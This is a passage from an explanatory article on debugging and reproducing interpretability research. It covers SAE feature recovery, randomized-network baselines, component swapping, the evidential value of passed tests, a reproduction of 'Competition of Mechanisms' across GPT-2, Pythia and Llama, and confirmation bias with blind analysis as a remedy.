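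Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. Low recovery on that data is therefore not evidence of a bug. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, so someone reimplementing TopK could test their code on that version of the data.

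*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomized network. A probe accuracy of 70 percent is impressive if chance is 50 percent, but much less so if the probe gets 68 percent on random weights. The paper also suggests randomizing a single block or using a partly trained model, which can show where in the network or when in training the result appears. If new code gives the same answer for a trained and a random network, either the method doesn't depend on training or the code isn't reading the model properly. Running the reference code on the same two networks would help tell which.

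### Locating the cause

The cheapest way to separate the explanations is to keep as much as possible the same and change one thing at a time.

1. **Run the reference code on its own example.** If it doesn't give the published result, the cause may be a library version, the data or the publication itself. Comparing it with the new code is premature.
2. **Run the new code on exactly the same inputs.** These include the model weights, the token numbers and anything random. If the outputs now match, the programs were probably working from different inputs, and the new code for the method is unlikely to be the cause.
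3. **Swap one component at a time.** Candidates include the data loader, the model code, the method's formula and the metric.
4. **Change the model or the data.** This comes last, because a new model adds explanations that the first three steps can't exclude.

Researchers should swap components between the two programs in both directions. Suppose the reference code scores 60 and the new code scores 40. The new code scores 57 with the reference data loader, and the reference code scores 43 with the new loader. The loader then accounts for 17 of the 20 points in either program. If the reference code had instead scored 58 with the new loader, that loader would do little harm by itself, and the researcher should look for something in the new code that interacts with it.

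A successful swap shows where the difference is, but not which version is right. Kurek and colleagues closed most of the gap in LRP scores by restoring the older code's choices, but that doesn't show those choices were better. The researcher still has to compare both versions with the paper's derivation, or with an equality the method must satisfy.

At the fourth step, both programs may agree on the new model and still be wrong. For example, two attribution programs written for Llama could both leave out OLMo's extra normalization and give the same shares on OLMo-3. Their shared error could then look like evidence that the model works differently, so the exactness tests have to be rerun on every new architecture.

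### What a passed test is worth

A passed test lowers the chance of a bug more when buggy code rarely passes it. Suppose that 30 percent of new implementations contain a bug that matters, and that a set of tests passes 20 percent of the time when there is such a bug and 95 percent of the time when there isn't. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for interpretability code.

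Out of 1,000 implementations, 300 have a bug and 60 of those pass. Of the 700 correct ones, 665 pass. The chance that an implementation has a bug, given that it passed, is

60 / (60 + 665) ≈ 8 percent.

Of the 275 that fail, 240 (87 percent) have a bug. The other 35 are correct but fail for another reason, such as a tolerance that is too strict.

The 20 percent is an average over all the bugs the code might contain, and it depends on what the tests check. The tests might always catch arithmetic errors and never catch a wrong layer, token position or dataset. If they miss a fifth of all bugs, buggy code passes 20 percent of the time. If they miss half, it passes 50 percent of the time, and the chance of a bug after a pass rises from 8 percent to 18 percent. Passing is no evidence against a bug that the tests never check for, such as a wrong layer in the J-lens port.

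More tests help only if they can fail for different reasons. An independent second set with the same pass rates would reduce the 8 percent to about 2 percent. If the second set instead exercised the same code as the first, the figure would stay at about 8 percent, because every bug that got past the first set would also get past the second.

A tester can roughly estimate the pass rate by deliberately inserting bugs. If four of 20 pass undetected, the estimate is 20 percent, but with so few trials the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 percent. That range puts the chance of a remaining bug between 3 and 17 percent. The estimate also assumes that the inserted bugs resemble accidental ones.

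By the same arithmetic, a plausible result is weak evidence that the code is correct. If correct code gives a plausible result 90 percent of the time and buggy code does so 80 percent of the time, a plausible result lowers the chance of a bug only from 30 to 28 percent.

### A finding that weakened on a new model

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), a reproduction of a 2024 paper by Ortu and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. Ortu and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with the fact, "Apple", or copy "Google" from the false statement. They found that a few attention heads largely determine which it does.

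Dotsinski and colleagues started from the released code, which was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they ran. According to the original paper, the models completed every prompt correctly when the "Redefine" sentence was absent, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts and Pythia 6.9B for 9,137. Running the original filter with its original library versions might show whether the filter was faulty or the paper described it wrongly.

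After filtering the prompts again, Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced most of the findings on both models. Attention modules affected the outcome more than MLPs did, and a few heads dominated. Strengthening two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of factual answers from 5 to 46 percent, close to the original increase from 4 to 50 percent. But neither the new results nor the original ones supported the claim that Pythia stores factual information at the subject position.

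This is good evidence that the published results follow from the method, but weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the two studies shared much of their code and used the same model library.

The effect was much smaller on Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues chose heads for that model by the same procedure, but changing them raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 percent. They leave open whether Llama spreads the computation over more heads or the logit lens fails to identify the important ones.

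Another possible cause is the final norm, which their printed formula for the logit lens omits before multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding. If the code omits it too, logits would rise across the layers simply because the vectors get longer. That could contribute to two results they found hard to explain, the near absence of any signal in Llama's first 15 layers and the sharp jump at the last layer. Repeating the plots with the norm would test this. Patching each head directly would show whether a few heads matter, without relying on the lens.

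The finding also depended on the prompts, even in GPT-2 small. More than half of the prompts came from the car and computer categories, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other categories, the model still usually copied the false statement after the intervention. The model and the code stayed the same while the data changed, so a finding that holds only for some prompts is a better explanation than a bug.

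Turning the second sentence into a question raised factual answers to 50 percent with no intervention. Strengthening the two heads then raised the figure to 94 percent, but Dotsinski and colleagues disclose that this excludes 1,403 prompts for which the model gave neither answer. As a share of all 4,329 prompts, factual answers rose to 64 percent. A reimplementation that divided by all the prompts would appear to disagree by 30 points, although both calculations are correct.

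### When the gap stays unexplained

If a researcher runs out of time before finding the cause, the most useful report gives both results, the library versions, the spread across repeated runs, and every swap or test that failed to eliminate the difference. Readers can then see which explanations remain. Publishing the output for each example also helps, because readers can't tell from an average whether all examples changed a little or a few changed a lot.

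Kurek and colleagues reported their unexplained GradCAM gap, but they used one random seed for all their experiments, so readers can't use repeated runs to judge the other small discrepancies.

Separating planned checks from later ones also helps. Li fixed the pass mark and two of the controls before measuring the three main settings, and marked every later analysis with a dagger so that readers can see which tests Li might have chosen because of how the results looked. When the cause of a difference is unknown, "We could not reproduce this" is a fair conclusion, but calling the original result wrong requires evidence against the other explanations.

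### Looking for bugs only in unwelcome results

Conversely, researchers may not look for a bug when they get the result they wanted. Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, describes a study that followed three molecular-biology laboratories through 165 experiments. In 88 percent of the cases where results didn't fit expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment. They gave expected results little or no scrutiny.

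Nuzzo also reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman published a paper on voting in which the sign of one variable was reversed. An undergraduate found the error five years later while trying to replicate the work. Gelman explained that coding errors often give ridiculous results, which prompt a search for the bug, but these results had "seemed perfectly reasonable".

When researchers check surprising results more carefully, the errors that remain tend to favour their expectations, though the extra checking makes some sense because a bug can cause a surprise. Suppose 30 of 100 projects have a bug, and half of those bugs push the result in the direction the researchers hoped for. If researchers check only unwelcome results and find 80 percent of the bugs there, 3 bugs remain in the unwelcome results and all 15 remain in the welcome ones. Five sixths of the remaining errors then favour the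 researchers' expectations. Nuzzo cites an analysis of more than 250 psychology papers that found a similar pattern. Over 90 percent of the errors large enough to change whether a result was statistically significant favoured what the researchers expected.

A reproduction has the same problem if the published number becomes the expected result. Dotsinski and colleagues mention "fixing coding errors that lead to result mismatches". Looking for errors only when results mismatch could easily miss an error that moved the results towards the published ones.

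One remedy is blind analysis, in which researchers decide that their code is finished before they know whether the result is welcome. Physicists sometimes have a program add a secret number to their data, and remove the number only after they finish checking the analysis. An interpretability researcher could do the same with the final comparison, or hide which scores came from the trained network and which from the random one. Identity and exactness tests would still work because they don't depend on the hidden labels.
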